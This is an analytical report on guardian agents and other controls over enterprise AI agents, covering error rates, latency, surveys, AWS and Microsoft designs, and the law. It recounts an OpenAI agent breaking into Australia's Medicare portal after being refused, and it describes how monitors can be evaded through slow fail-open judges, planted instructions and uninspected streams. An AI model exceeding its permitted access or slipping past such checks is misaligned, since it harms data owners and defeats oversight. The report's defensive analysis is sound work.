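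For half of the imaginary company's alerts to be real, its guardian could wrongly flag at most one in about 10,500 permitted actions. A second check might achieve this. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. But both checks may well misjudge the same ambiguous emails, in which case the second would remove few false alerts. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines this by running AgentTrust's 174 rules and four model judges on the same actions.

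### Rules first, then a model

According to AI Era, Gartner's market guide recommends starting with the cheapest check, which is fixed rules, then moving to statistical monitoring of behaviour and then to a language model. In the refund task, a rule could confirm that the agent is using the employee's delegated identity. Statistical monitoring could flag an unusually large query. A language model could then check whether the employee's message asked for worldwide figures this time.

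The guide also lists reasons to go straight to the model, including ambiguous context, earlier suspicious behaviour, high stakes, and questions that rules clearly can't answer. These exceptions are so broad that a cautious company might send most of its outgoing messages to the model, since almost any email containing customer data could count as high stakes.

The share of calls that reach the model largely determines the delay. Suppose the rules take 5 milliseconds on every call, and 5% of calls go on to a model that takes 800 milliseconds:

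mean added delay = 5 + (0.05 × 800) = 45 milliseconds

A task with 20 tool calls would take 0.9 seconds longer on average. Most calls would wait 5 milliseconds, but some would wait 805. These figures leave out the statistical stage, which could be nearly as fast as the rules if it only compares a row count with a stored range.

In AgentTrust's measurements, the rules took a median of 2 milliseconds and the model took a mean of about 1.6 seconds. If 5% of calls went to the model, the average delay would be about 82 milliseconds. But AgentTrust consults its model on every action that the rules haven't blocked. At a company that permits nearly everything, nearly every action would go to the model, and the average delay would approach 1.6 seconds.

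In a small trial, AgentTrust consulted the model only when the rules returned a warning or a request for review. Compared with a broader trigger, this kept about 80% of the reduction in missed violations and added about 30% as many extra false alarms. The other 20% was lost because the model never checks actions that the rules wrongly allow outright, which is a weakness of checking with rules first.

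Other measurements vary widely with the judge's design. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports on a model that handles short inputs on one AI chip, and *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers guardrails for robots and similar agents. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares a model judge with a faster check that follows an editable tree of policies.

| Check | Added delay |
|---|---|
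| NOMOS, fixed rules | 3 microseconds per decision |
| AgentTrust, fixed rules | 2 milliseconds per action |
| Persona Guardrail, one model | Under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls |
| Robot guardrails, one model call per check | 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task |
| Jev-Guard, policy tree | 1.33 seconds per task |
| AgentTrust, model judge | 1.6 seconds per action |
| Jev-Guard, model judge | 4.80 seconds per task |
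| Robot guardrails, several model calls or long reasoning | 7.59 to 22.81 seconds per task |

One million actions a day is about 12 a second, and the slowest 1% of Persona Guardrail's calls took more than 100 milliseconds only at a load of 30 calls a second. Speed is therefore not a decisive objection to a small judge that reads one short message, but it is a stronger objection to one that reads long histories or reasons at length. In one of ORBIT's scenarios, the agents got only about 40% of their turns because waiting for the monitor used up so much of the allotted time.

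Jev-Guard's policy tree was faster than the model judge, but agents completed fewer normal tasks with it (51 of 64, compared with 57).

Designers must also decide what happens when the AI judge doesn't answer in time. In the tests, MAS-Guard cancelled any system-level check that took longer than 45 seconds and let the action through. This limits delays, but an attacker who could slow the judge down could get past it.

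The cost in money is harder to determine. Translating NOMOS's policy with a leading commercial model cost $1.02, and there were no further costs for model calls. Fifty of ORBIT's coding runs cost $40.76 with the monitor on, or 82 cents each, but that includes the agents, which ran on a much larger model than the monitor.

### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these studies compares a good model judge with a good set of data rules on the decisions that companies face. StepShield's rules were poor, MAS-Guard's covered routes and formats, and AgentTrust's looked for patterns in text. A fair test would run row filters, a data-flow engine and a model judge on the same real data-access decisions, such as queries, file reads and outgoing emails. All three should receive the same facts about identity, data labels and recipients, because a rule without labels or a judge without the employee's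 request would fail for lack of information.

*Persona Guardrail* points out that the share of actions a guardian blocks is not an error rate, because nobody has established which blocks were right. To measure the error rate, people who know the company's policy would have to label each action. *Jev-Guard* has the same gap. Its policy tree refused 25 proposed actions during normal tasks, and the paper doesn't call these refusals false alarms because even a normal task can include a mistaken step.

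The test would also need far more permitted actions than current ones contain. If a guardian wrongly flags none of 80 permitted actions, its actual rate of false alarms could still be almost 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 permitted actions with no false alarms. Violations wouldn't need to be as rare in the test as in real life, because testers can include plenty and weight the results to match. The study of hijacked agents first tried discarding attacks until they were rare enough, which made the margin of error for one detector about two and a half times as wide, and then used weighting instead.

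Finally, the testers should record which model gave each verdict. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* requested Claude Opus 5 for one of its judges, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. A company that rents its judge could also get a different model after testing, so it would need to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

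## What data incidents and surveys show about these controls

Researchers choose the violations in a test set, so tests can't show which failures are common in practice. How common each failure is affects which controls a company should buy first. Credentials and row filters matter most if agents mostly reach data they should never have had access to, while data-flow rules and model judges will prevent more harm if agents mostly misuse access they were rightly given. Real incidents and surveys of companies offer some evidence about this, though less than the headlines about them suggest.

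### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare website, which belongs to the agency Services Australia.

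The agent had no permission to see the non-public part of the portal. According to OpenAI's email to the agency, a weakness in the public interface let it in "without a private account or password". The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server.

The agent copied statistical totals, not individual records, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. The loss was therefore small compared with an ordinary data breach. A month later, a breach at the energy company Origin Energy exposed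 the card and bank details of about 900,000 current and former customers. The Medicare case alarmed the government mainly because of how the agent behaved. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent had been told "no" by blocks and had found a way around them.

Discovery was slow:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
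| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach in a review of past runs | 53 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The government's systems never raised an alarm. OpenAI found the breach only because it searched through what it called billions of evaluation and training runs. A guardian that watched the agent live might have eliminated most of the 53 days before OpenAI found the breach. It would have done little to shorten the next 44 days, when people at OpenAI and then in Canberra already had the information. OpenAI took 30 days to write to the agency, using a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

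### Which controls could have applied

The judgements in this table are inferences from the published accounts, not findings by investigators.

| Control | Who would have had to run it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the data platform | Services Australia | Could have kept non-public statistics from the account behind the public reports, but not protected program files on the server |
| Fixed rules on tool calls | OpenAI | Would have stopped the agent if the portal wasn't on a list of approved sites |
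| Model judge | OpenAI | Would probably have noticed that breaking into a server goes beyond researching medical spending |
| Independent guardian | OpenAI | Could have applied either kind of check, if OpenAI had connected it to its training runs |

A list of approved sites offers limited protection. An agent that researches medical spending has a good reason to visit a portal of Medicare statistics, so the list might well have included it. The rules would then have had to distinguish normal report requests from abnormal ones. A model judge is better suited to that than fixed rules, though OpenAI's own reviewer for coding agents missed some overreaching actions in tests.

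A simpler option is a circuit breaker, which halts an agent when it crosses a set threshold, such as a number of refusals. If government websites have already refused a research agent several times, something has gone wrong with either the agent or its task, and a person should look. The rule works without any knowledge of what the agent is trying to do, but it would also halt an agent that met a few broken links, so someone would have to set the number carefully.

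In this case, the agent and the data belonged to different organisations, whereas most of the guardian products described so far assume that one company controls both. Services Australia couldn't have attached a guardian to OpenAI's agent or written rules for its tool calls. It could only secure its own server. The agent got past Services Australia's defences but failed at the Institute of Health and Welfare, which suggests that ordinary defences can work. One agent on one task is too little evidence to compare the two agencies, but the incident supports the argument for putting some controls next to the data, where they apply to every agent, including those run by other organisations.

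### Faster notice in New South Wales

OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal, according to Infobae. Chris Minns, the premier of New South Wales, said another OpenAI agent accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office. Infobae calls this access improper but doesn't report which records the agent read or how it got in, so it is hard to judge whether a row filter would have helped.

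Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now watches its models live during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to discover the incident and to notify the state of it within 48 hours. For Medicare, notification came 83 days after the breach.

That is a large improvement, but the evidence for it is the company's own account of one incident. The alarm also didn't keep the agent out of the database.

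Part of the improvement may also have come from the fact that OpenAI was under investigation by then, which gave it a strong reason to write to the right person quickly. A monitor helps a company discover an incident sooner, but how soon notice follows depends on the people who receive the alert.

### Why public cases are a skewed sample

In both Australian cases, the agent reached data that nobody had given it access to. Failures of this kind are more likely to become public, because when an agent breaks into another organisation's server, the victim has a reason to complain. If an employee's agent includes too many customers' names in an email to a colleague, the company may never notice, and it has little reason to tell anyone if it does. Gartner's forecast that at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will come from internal breaches of policy could therefore be right even if every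 case in the news is a break-in.

Disclosure also depends on whether companies look for incidents and choose to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, his company reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A search that large provides some evidence that such cases didn't occur, but most companies that run agents have not announced any search.

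Australia plans to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, which should produce a more complete record. What gets reported will depend largely on when a model counts as out of control, which the government's statement doesn't define, according to Infobae.

### What the surveys count as an incident

Surveys can reach companies that would never announce a failure. In June and July 2026, Gartner surveyed 298 infrastructure and operations leaders, the people who run companies' computer systems, in the US and UK. The news site IT-Online reports that 95% of their organisations had at least one agent-related incident in the previous 12 months, while 70% of the leaders believed that their agents operate within safe boundaries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 65% of them had an incident and still thought their agents were safe. Both answers can be true, because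 a company can fix a fault and then feel confident, but the confidence seems premature when 95% of organisations had an incident within a year.

IT-Online's report doesn't define "incident". It describes circuit breakers, which only 15% had, as a way to stop "runaway agent errors or infinite logic loops". This suggests a broad meaning that would include both an agent that runs up a bill by repeating the same query all night and one that leaks customer records.

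Other surveys covered narrower questions. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) presents a survey of 900 senior technology leaders, also in the US and UK, about security and privacy incidents. ETV Bharat's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026) covers a ServiceNow survey of 500 security leaders in India, and Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026) reports ServiceNow's figure for the UK. Gravitee and ServiceNow both sell software for managing agents. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA.

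| Survey | What it counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, US and UK | Any agent-related incident in 12 months | 95% |
| ServiceNow, India | An agent security incident in the past year | 92% |
| ServiceNow, UK | An "agentic security incident" in the last year | 88% |
| EMA | Agents acting beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Gravitee, US and UK | An agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year | 52% |

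Gartner and Gravitee surveyed the same two countries in the same year, but their results differ by 43 percentage points. Wording probably explains much of the gap, and the choice of respondents may explain some of the rest. Answers within a single survey can also be hard to reconcile. In Gravitee's, 52% reported an incident in the past year, but 58% had at some point revoked an agent's access during a live incident. Some of those live incidents may have happened more than a year before the survey or been unrelated to security or privacy.

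None of these figures separates agents that had too much access from agents that misused access they were meant to have. EMA's question comes closest, but an agent can exceed its intended scope in either way. The survey would count both a refund agent that reads the whole table through a service account and one that reads only permitted rows but sends them to a stranger.

### One incident a year is easy to reach

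Counting the organisations with at least one incident also makes large users of agents look careless. Suppose that each agent has a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, and that the agents fail independently (both assumptions are simplifications). The chance that a company has at least one incident is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ

where n is its number of agents. A company with 15 agents has a 26% chance, and a company with 150 has a 95% chance, although their agents are equally safe. In Gravitee's survey, the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% between April and November 2026. Growth like that could push up the share reporting an incident even if no agent became more dangerous.

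The same arithmetic can make an effective control look useless. If a company with 150 agents installs a guardian that cuts each agent's risk of an incident from 2% to 1%, but the company also doubles its fleet to 300 agents that year, its chance of at least one incident is still 95%. Incidents per agent, or better still per million actions, would show the improvement.

### Controls that act too late

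The surveys are more useful on what companies can do once something goes wrong. In ServiceNow's Indian survey, 51% had automatic detection of unusual agent behaviour, but 67% couldn't act on it automatically. At least 18% could therefore detect a misbehaving agent automatically but needed a person to respond. Only 36% contained their incident within 24 hours.

Gravitee reports that 6% of organisations can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. The Medicare break-in lasted about an hour, from about 4am to 5am, so even those organisations might have acted too late. Only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier. OpenAI had to reconstruct events from 53 days earlier to find its breach, so most of these organisations would have struggled to find a similar breach by looking back.

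Enforcement is also patchy. Gravitee reports that organisations apply a policy on what agents can do to an average of 51% of their agents, and that only 17% of organisations give each agent its own identity. The vendors benefit from such findings, and respondents may overrate or underrate their own systems. Still, the low figures for revoking access and reconstructing events are more believable than the incident rates, because respondents have little reason to understate their own abilities.

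### Why adoption figures conflict

An incident rate also depends on how many companies use agents, and published figures for that vary widely. The survey behind Gartner's market guide, conducted in May and June 2025, found that 17% of organisations had deployed agents. Gartner (2025) reports that 75% of 360 IT application leaders surveyed in the same two months were "piloting, were deploying or had already deployed some form of AI agents".

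Most of the gap between 17% and 75% comes from differences in the questions. The 17% covers only finished deployments, while the 75% also includes pilots and deployments under way, and the phrase "some form" lets respondents count a simple assistant. The 360 leaders also managed business software at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees, so they were more likely than most to have come across an agent.

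The market guide is also cited for the claim that nearly 70% of organisations already use agents. AI Era's detailed summary of the guide gives only the 17% and a further 42% that planned to deploy within a year, which total 59%. The closest match among Gartner's published numbers is a survey of more than 2,000 executives from the second quarter of 2026, in which 71% expected to deploy agentic AI within 12 months (Gartner, 2026). But that figure measures expected, not current, use, and the survey took place after the guide came out in February. The 70% figure is best left unused until its source is found.

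The 2026 survey also found that only 21% of organisations had the capabilities to govern agents. Some of the 71% may gain those capabilities before they deploy agents, but many will probably deploy first.

If 95% of Gartner's infrastructure leaders had an incident with their agents, nearly all of them must have had agents. Only a year earlier, a broader Gartner survey put deployment at 17%. Adoption has grown quickly, but a rise from 17% to 95% in a year is implausible. More likely, the later survey reached companies that already used agents, or its respondents used the word "agent" more broadly. Either way, the 95% applies only to companies like those surveyed.

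### Incident rates with and without a guardian

None of these surveys shows how many incidents a guardian prevents, because none compares organisations that have one with organisations that don't. The closest evidence is Gravitee's results by industry, in which financial firms had the strongest controls and also the most incidents, at 66%. The controls are very unlikely to have caused the incidents. Banks hold data worth stealing, may run more agents, and may notice failures that a company with weaker controls would miss. They may also have strengthened their controls because of earlier incidents.

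Gartner's survey has the same problem. Of the 298 organisations, about 45 had circuit breakers and about 15 had no incident, but the published figures don't show how many were in both groups, so we can't tell how much the circuit breakers helped.

| Possible overlap | Incident rate with circuit breakers | Incident rate without |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 incident-free organisations had them | 67% (30 of 45) | 100% (253 of 253) |
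| None of the 15 had them | 100% (45 of 45) | 94% (238 of 253) |

Given these totals, circuit breakers could have prevented a third of companies from having any incident, or they could have had no effect. Publishing the number of companies that had both a circuit breaker and an incident would narrow this range. That number would still be hard to interpret, because some companies probably installed circuit breakers after an incident, and a breaker that stops a runaway agent may itself generate an incident report.

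Comparing one company before and after it installs a guardian is also misleading, because the guardian reveals incidents the company would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's records showed no Medicare breach until it searched its old runs in August. A company that starts watching its agents should expect its recorded incidents to rise at first, even if the real number falls.

A better test would randomly assign a company's agents to two groups, with the guardian blocking violations in one and only logging them in the other. People would have to count incidents by checking samples of database and email logs from each group. If they relied on the guardian's alerts, the blocking group would have almost no incidents by definition, and violations that the guardian missed would go uncounted in both groups. The company would also have to accept some violations in the group without blocking, so it might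 exclude agents that handle card numbers, and the test would then leave out the most important cases.

If 2% of unprotected agents cause an incident in a year and the guardian halves that rate, the test would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies run that many, so several would have to pool their results and agree beforehand on what counts as an incident.

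## How guardians fit into agent governance, and who oversees them

Few companies will wait for a trial that large, and they can combine several controls in the meantime. The four views conflict less when each control does a different job. In the refund task, the database can limit what the agent reads, fixed rules can limit where the data goes, and a model judge can handle the emails that the rules can't settle.

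### The refund request from start to finish

Suppose the company has all of these controls. The employee asks her agent to summarise European refunds and email the summary to Jana, the contractor helping with the audit.

| Part | What it decides | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of agents | Whether the company has approved this agent | The agent's owner, purpose and permitted tools |
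| Identity system | Whether the employee and the agent are who they claim to be | A short-lived token that names both |
| Gateway | Whether this agent may call this tool for this employee | The call, with facts from the registry and the token |
| Guardian | Whether the call fits the employee's request | Permission, a refusal with a reason, or a referral |
| Data platform | Which rows and columns to return | 3,000 rows without card numbers, labelled as customer data |
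| Audit trail | Nothing | A single record of the task for investigators |
| Reviewer | The cases that the guardian refers | Approval of one email, or a request to change the policy |

The query and the email both pass through the gateway and the guardian, but the data platform takes part only in the query. When the agent tries to send the email, a data-flow rule works only if the platform's "customer data" label is still attached to the draft. Losing that label is probably the easiest way for this arrangement to fail, because the database, the agent platform and the mail service come from three suppliers. Each part should also record the same task number, or investigators will have to match events in the audit trail by time.

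Suppose the draft names 40 customers whose refunds Jana wants to examine. The guardian can't tell whether the audit covers individual customers, so it refers the email to a person. Whoever is responsible for the customer data is a better reviewer than the employee, who made the request herself. The approval should cover only this text and this recipient, so that the agent can't add an attachment afterwards.

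Referrals must also be rare. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warned in August 2026 that people who receive constant requests will approve them by reflex, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. NIST pointed to an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" before the agent starts. For the refund task, the plan might allow one query for European refunds and one email to Jana, and anything else would stop the agent. A flight plan suits routine work better than an investigation, where each step depends on what the agent has just found.

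### AWS's design for a customer-service agent

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a design with most of these parts in *Building agentic AI applications with a modern data mesh strategy on AWS*. In a data mesh, each department publishes its own data, and a central team controls who may use it. The gateway has two interceptors, custom programs that can inspect, change or stop traffic. One handles requests to a tool, and the other handles the tool's responses.

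In AWS's example, a customer asks where order 12345 is and whether it is too late to return some headphones.

1. The agent asks the gateway which tools it has. The response interceptor removes any that the support representative may not use, which leaves four.
2. The agent asks which tables it can read. The request interceptor checks that the token allows access to orders, and the tool returns three tables.
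3. The agent asks what the orders table contains. Lake Formation, AWS's service for data permissions, leaves out the payment method and billing address.
4. The agent writes a query. The query tool accepts only queries that read data, and it adds the customer's identity. Lake Formation uses that identity to return only this customer's rows. If the query would scan more than a set amount of data, such as 100 MB, the query engine cancels it.
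5. The agent searches a separate store of documents for the returns policy.
6. The agent combines the results into an answer.

Lake Formation can also hide individual cells, such as the billing address in some rows but not others. Each tool receives its own narrow token, so the order tool couldn't use its token to search the documents.

A policy engine checks each call after the request interceptor runs and before the call reaches the tool. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a rule that lets a refund agent process refunds under $500. The engine refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rules that permit it.

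The interceptor and the engine make up for each other's limits. According to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS post, the engine decides in under a millisecond and logs every decision, but it can't look anything up. An interceptor can consult other systems, but it is slower and its developers have to set up the logging. The interceptor can find a fact and pass it to the engine. For example, the engine can't compare dates, so it can't check whether the refund index is up to date. An interceptor could calculate the index's age in hours, and a rule in the engine could then refuse requests when the index is more than 24 hours old.

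The engine can make the wrong decision if the facts it receives are wrong or incomplete. In one AWS example, an insurer lets users in the EU see summaries of claims but not individual claims. The interceptor looks up each user's location, and the sample code marks anyone missing from its list as "UNKNOWN". The example starts with a rule that permits every signed-in user to call every tool, so a rule that blocks only users marked "EU" would still let "UNKNOWN" users see individual claims. It would be safer to let users see individual claims only if their location is on an approved list.

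In June 2026, AWS added checks for planted instructions and sensitive data to the policy engine, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). AWS describes the enforcement as deterministic. The engine may reliably block every flagged call, but the checks can still miss a planted instruction or flag harmless text.

Some traffic also bypasses the response interceptor. AWS's *Types of interceptors* explains that when a tool streams its response, the gateway forwards progress updates and log messages without inspection. Card numbers in a progress update would therefore not be redacted. For some connection types, AWS also suggests excluding large response bodies from inspection, because the interceptor can't handle more than 6 MB. The refund table would probably fit, but a bulk export might not.

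The layers in AWS's example depend on the same sign-in, so AWS's claim that no single point of failure can expose unauthorised data is too strong. If the sign-in attaches the wrong customer to the session, the row filter will return that customer's orders. The filter on the document search, which AWS also counts as an access control, only selects policies about electronics in the example, regardless of who is asking.

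Another limit is that the agent can offer a customer something it can't do, even when every access control works. In its final answer, it offers to start a return, although all four of its tools can only read data. AWS suggests useful tests, such as requesting another customer's order and checking that the result is empty, but it reports no error rates.

### When two layers disagree

In AWS's design, every layer has to permit a call, so the strictest layer sets the limit. If the guardian approves a query for worldwide refunds but the employee is allowed to see only European ones, the database still returns only the European rows.

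Letting any layer refuse a call protects data, but it also blocks more permitted calls. If five layers each wrongly refuse 1% of permitted calls, and their mistakes are independent, the agent loses 4.9% of its permitted calls (1 − 0.99⁵). Even so, the guardian should be able to narrow an agent's access but never widen it. If it could overrule the other layers when it rates a call as very likely safe, anyone who fooled it could open the database. If the policy is too strict, a person should change it.

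A company can check whether a new rule would block legitimate work before enforcing it. AWS lets a new rule run in a log-only mode, in which the engine records what the rule would have done but ignores the rule when making its decision. If the rule would block 15 legitimate emails a day, the company can find out without losing any of them.

Refusals can also end up in different logs. An interceptor can return a refusal before the call reaches the policy engine, so an auditor who reads only the engine's log could miss the refusal.

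### When the guardian is down

If the guardian doesn't answer, the company has to either stop the agent's work (fail closed) or let it continue unchecked (fail open). Vendors choose different defaults. Microsoft's Copilot Studio fails open after one second. Akto, whose guardian runs on the AWS gateway, fails closed by default but has a setting to fail open.

At the imaginary company with one million actions and 100 violations a day, the guardian misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted actions. If it is also down 0.1% of the time, that adds up to almost nine hours a year.

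| | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra violations that get through in a year | About 35 | 0 |
| Extra permitted actions stopped in a year | 0 | About 365,000 |

The guardian misses about 1,800 violations a year when it is working, and failing open adds only 2% to that number. Failing closed increases the number of wrongly stopped actions by 10%, and the extra ones all occur within those nine hours. On these figures, failing open looks like the better choice.

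But the figures are calculated as if violations were spread evenly over the year, and an attacker who can slow the guardian down will act while it is slow. A short deadline makes this easier. A model judge as slow as AgentTrust's, which averaged about 1.6 seconds, would often miss Copilot Studio's deadline even without an attack.

Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about what happens when a guardian fails to respond. Its guide for administrators offers a setting that blocks the agent in that case, but a note on the same page says the tool will run. Its guide for developers says that a late answer counts as "allow". Pangea, a vendor that connects to Copilot Studio, says the administrator's setting applies. A company that needs the agent to be blocked should test this by switching its guardian off.

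A single setting for how all agents behave when the guardian fails is a poor choice. The refund agent could keep querying the table, because the row filter and column mask still work, and its email to Jana could wait in a queue. Some work can't wait, and Gartner analyst Nathan Hill says companies will find it harder to switch agents off as they come to depend on them, according to IT-Online. He advises them to identify the agents that must keep running. Those agents need a simpler backup control, such as a fixed list of recipients.

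### Who should own the guardian

A company that supplies both the agents and their guardian has a conflict of interest. It probably earns more when the agents do more work, and an accurate guardian would sometimes report failures in the company's own products. An independent supplier has less reason to hide those failures, and it can apply one policy across several platforms. But it has an incentive to raise too many alerts, because alerts are the most visible evidence that its product is worth the money.

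The main argument for a platform's own guardian is its deeper access. According to AI Era, Gartner expects independent guardians to eventually become more capable than built-in ones, but that depends on what the platforms let them do. Outside guardians can't redact a card number in Copilot Studio, but on AWS, Akto's guardian can redact a tool's results and hold a call until a person approves it, because it runs as one of the gateway's interceptors. The platform's interface may therefore matter more than who owns the guardian.

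The other argument for a platform's own guardian is that fewer companies receive the data. After the refund query, Copilot Studio could send an outside guardian tool results that include 9,000 values about customers, and could send them again before each later call. Akto records every call it guards in its own dashboard. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may store data in another region, and leaves customers to check that the provider complies with their regulations.

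A company whose agents all run on one platform has good reason to start with that platform's guardian, since an independent one would add another copy of the data and cover little extra. The case for an independent guardian is stronger once agents work across several platforms. Either way, the company should keep control of the policy, the logs and the off switch, so that it can replace the guardian's supplier without losing its rules or the evidence of how well they worked.

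### What could go wrong with the guardian

A guardian has to read much of the data it protects in order to catch leaks. In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers, a guardian blocks an email to a customer because a hidden copy is addressed to "hacker@evil.com". To make that decision, the guardian receives the conversation, the customer's address, the user's identity and the agent's reasons for its choice of tool. Anyone who broke into the guardian could read the same kinds of information for every agent it watches.

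A guardian might even receive working credentials. In AWS's sample code, the request interceptor adds temporary keys to the tool call so that the tool can query the database. Akto scans calls after such changes, so a guardian placed there could receive the keys. The keys expire quickly, but the company should remove them before the guardian or the audit trail stores the call.

An attacker can also misuse a guardian's power to block. When an outside guardian blocks a call in Copilot Studio, the agent stops and tells the user their message is blocked. Suppose a customer changes her name to text that looks like a planted instruction. The guardian might then block every refund summary that includes her record, and the finance team wouldn't get its figures, even though she had stolen nothing.

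A guardian may also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches, especially if both use the same model. Suppose planted instructions fool the agent in 5% of attacks and the guardian misses 5%. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks succeed, but if the same attacks fool both, 5% succeed, the same as with no guardian. Using a model from another supplier may reduce this overlap, which a company can measure by testing both on the same attacks and counting how often both fail.

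### Gartner's five controls for guardians

Gartner's market guide recommends five controls on guardians themselves, according to AI Era. The table gives an example of each control for the refund task, and the last column compares the controls with Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor: it must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

| Control | In the refund task | Anderson's demands |
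|---|---|---|
| Access control | The guardian has its own identity and can read drafts and labels, but can't query the customer table | Makes tampering harder |
| Input and output filtering | A filter looks for planted instructions before the guardian reads a customer's name | Makes tampering harder |
| Limits on actions, and a sandbox | The guardian can hold an email but not send one, and staff can undo its changes | Limits the damage from tampering |
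| Continuous monitoring | Staff get an alert if the number of blocked emails suddenly changes | May reveal that agents are bypassing the guardian |
| Permanent logs | Nobody can alter the dated record of each decision | Reveals some failures afterwards |

These precautions are sensible, but most address only tampering. They don't fully prevent it, because the filter that protects the guardian from planted instructions can miss some.

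None of the five ensures that every action passes through the guardian. Credentials can do more to enforce this. In AWS's sample design, the tool gets its database keys from the interceptor, so a call that bypasses the gateway should arrive without any. However, the sample code includes a fallback for finding the user's identity, and the protection holds only if that fallback doesn't give the call broader access. A company can also test coverage by having an agent email fake card numbers to an outside address that the company controls. If the guardian's log has no record of the email, the email bypassed the guardian.

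Even with these controls, an AI guardian is still too large to verify. If the guardian only advises a small policy engine, the company still has to trust the code that supplies the engine with facts, including the interceptors, but it can review and test that code.

Adding another AI system to watch the guardian would raise the same problems, so the chain of oversight has to end with people. They should be independent of the team that owns the agent, because that team will want fewer interruptions. They would approve changes to the guardian's policy and run the tests with fake data. They would also review a sample of the actions the guardian allowed, because reviewing only its alerts would not show them what it missed.

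### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for such uses. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

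Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A guardian could help by flagging problems and halting the agent, but it couldn't replace the human overseers.

An agent that only summarises refunds for staff probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. The guardian could become high-risk if the company used its records of employees' requests to evaluate their behaviour.

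The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the refund task because the table contains personal data. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not use it in ways that are incompatible with them. Checking refunds in an audit is probably compatible with the reason the company collected the data, but taking a customer list to a new employer isn't. Compliance depends on what the company actually does with the data, so an agent can't make a use lawful just by entering an approved purpose in a form.

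Article 5 also limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. If the summary doesn't need customers' names, the company will struggle to justify giving them to the agent. The same limit applies to the guardian's copies. A log could record that the agent read 3,000 European rows without storing the rows.

NIST's work is about identity, and Booth (2026) presented ten principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST also wants to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try.

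The principles support much of the combined design, but they don't require an AI guardian. NIST says "guardrails alone are insufficient". It recommends combining delegation, minimal permissions, separate policies and deterministic access decisions, none of which needs a language model, to stop an attacker from misusing an agent's authority.

NIST is still developing the details. In February, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked basic questions such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. It drew more than 600 responses, Biometric Update reports, and NIST accepts that current technology can't satisfy every principle. NIST plans to publish a practical guide, which would generally be voluntary for private companies.

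A guardian agent may help a company achieve results that the AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's principles call for, such as limited access, useful records and effective human oversight, but none of them requires a company to use one.

### Who answers for a mistake

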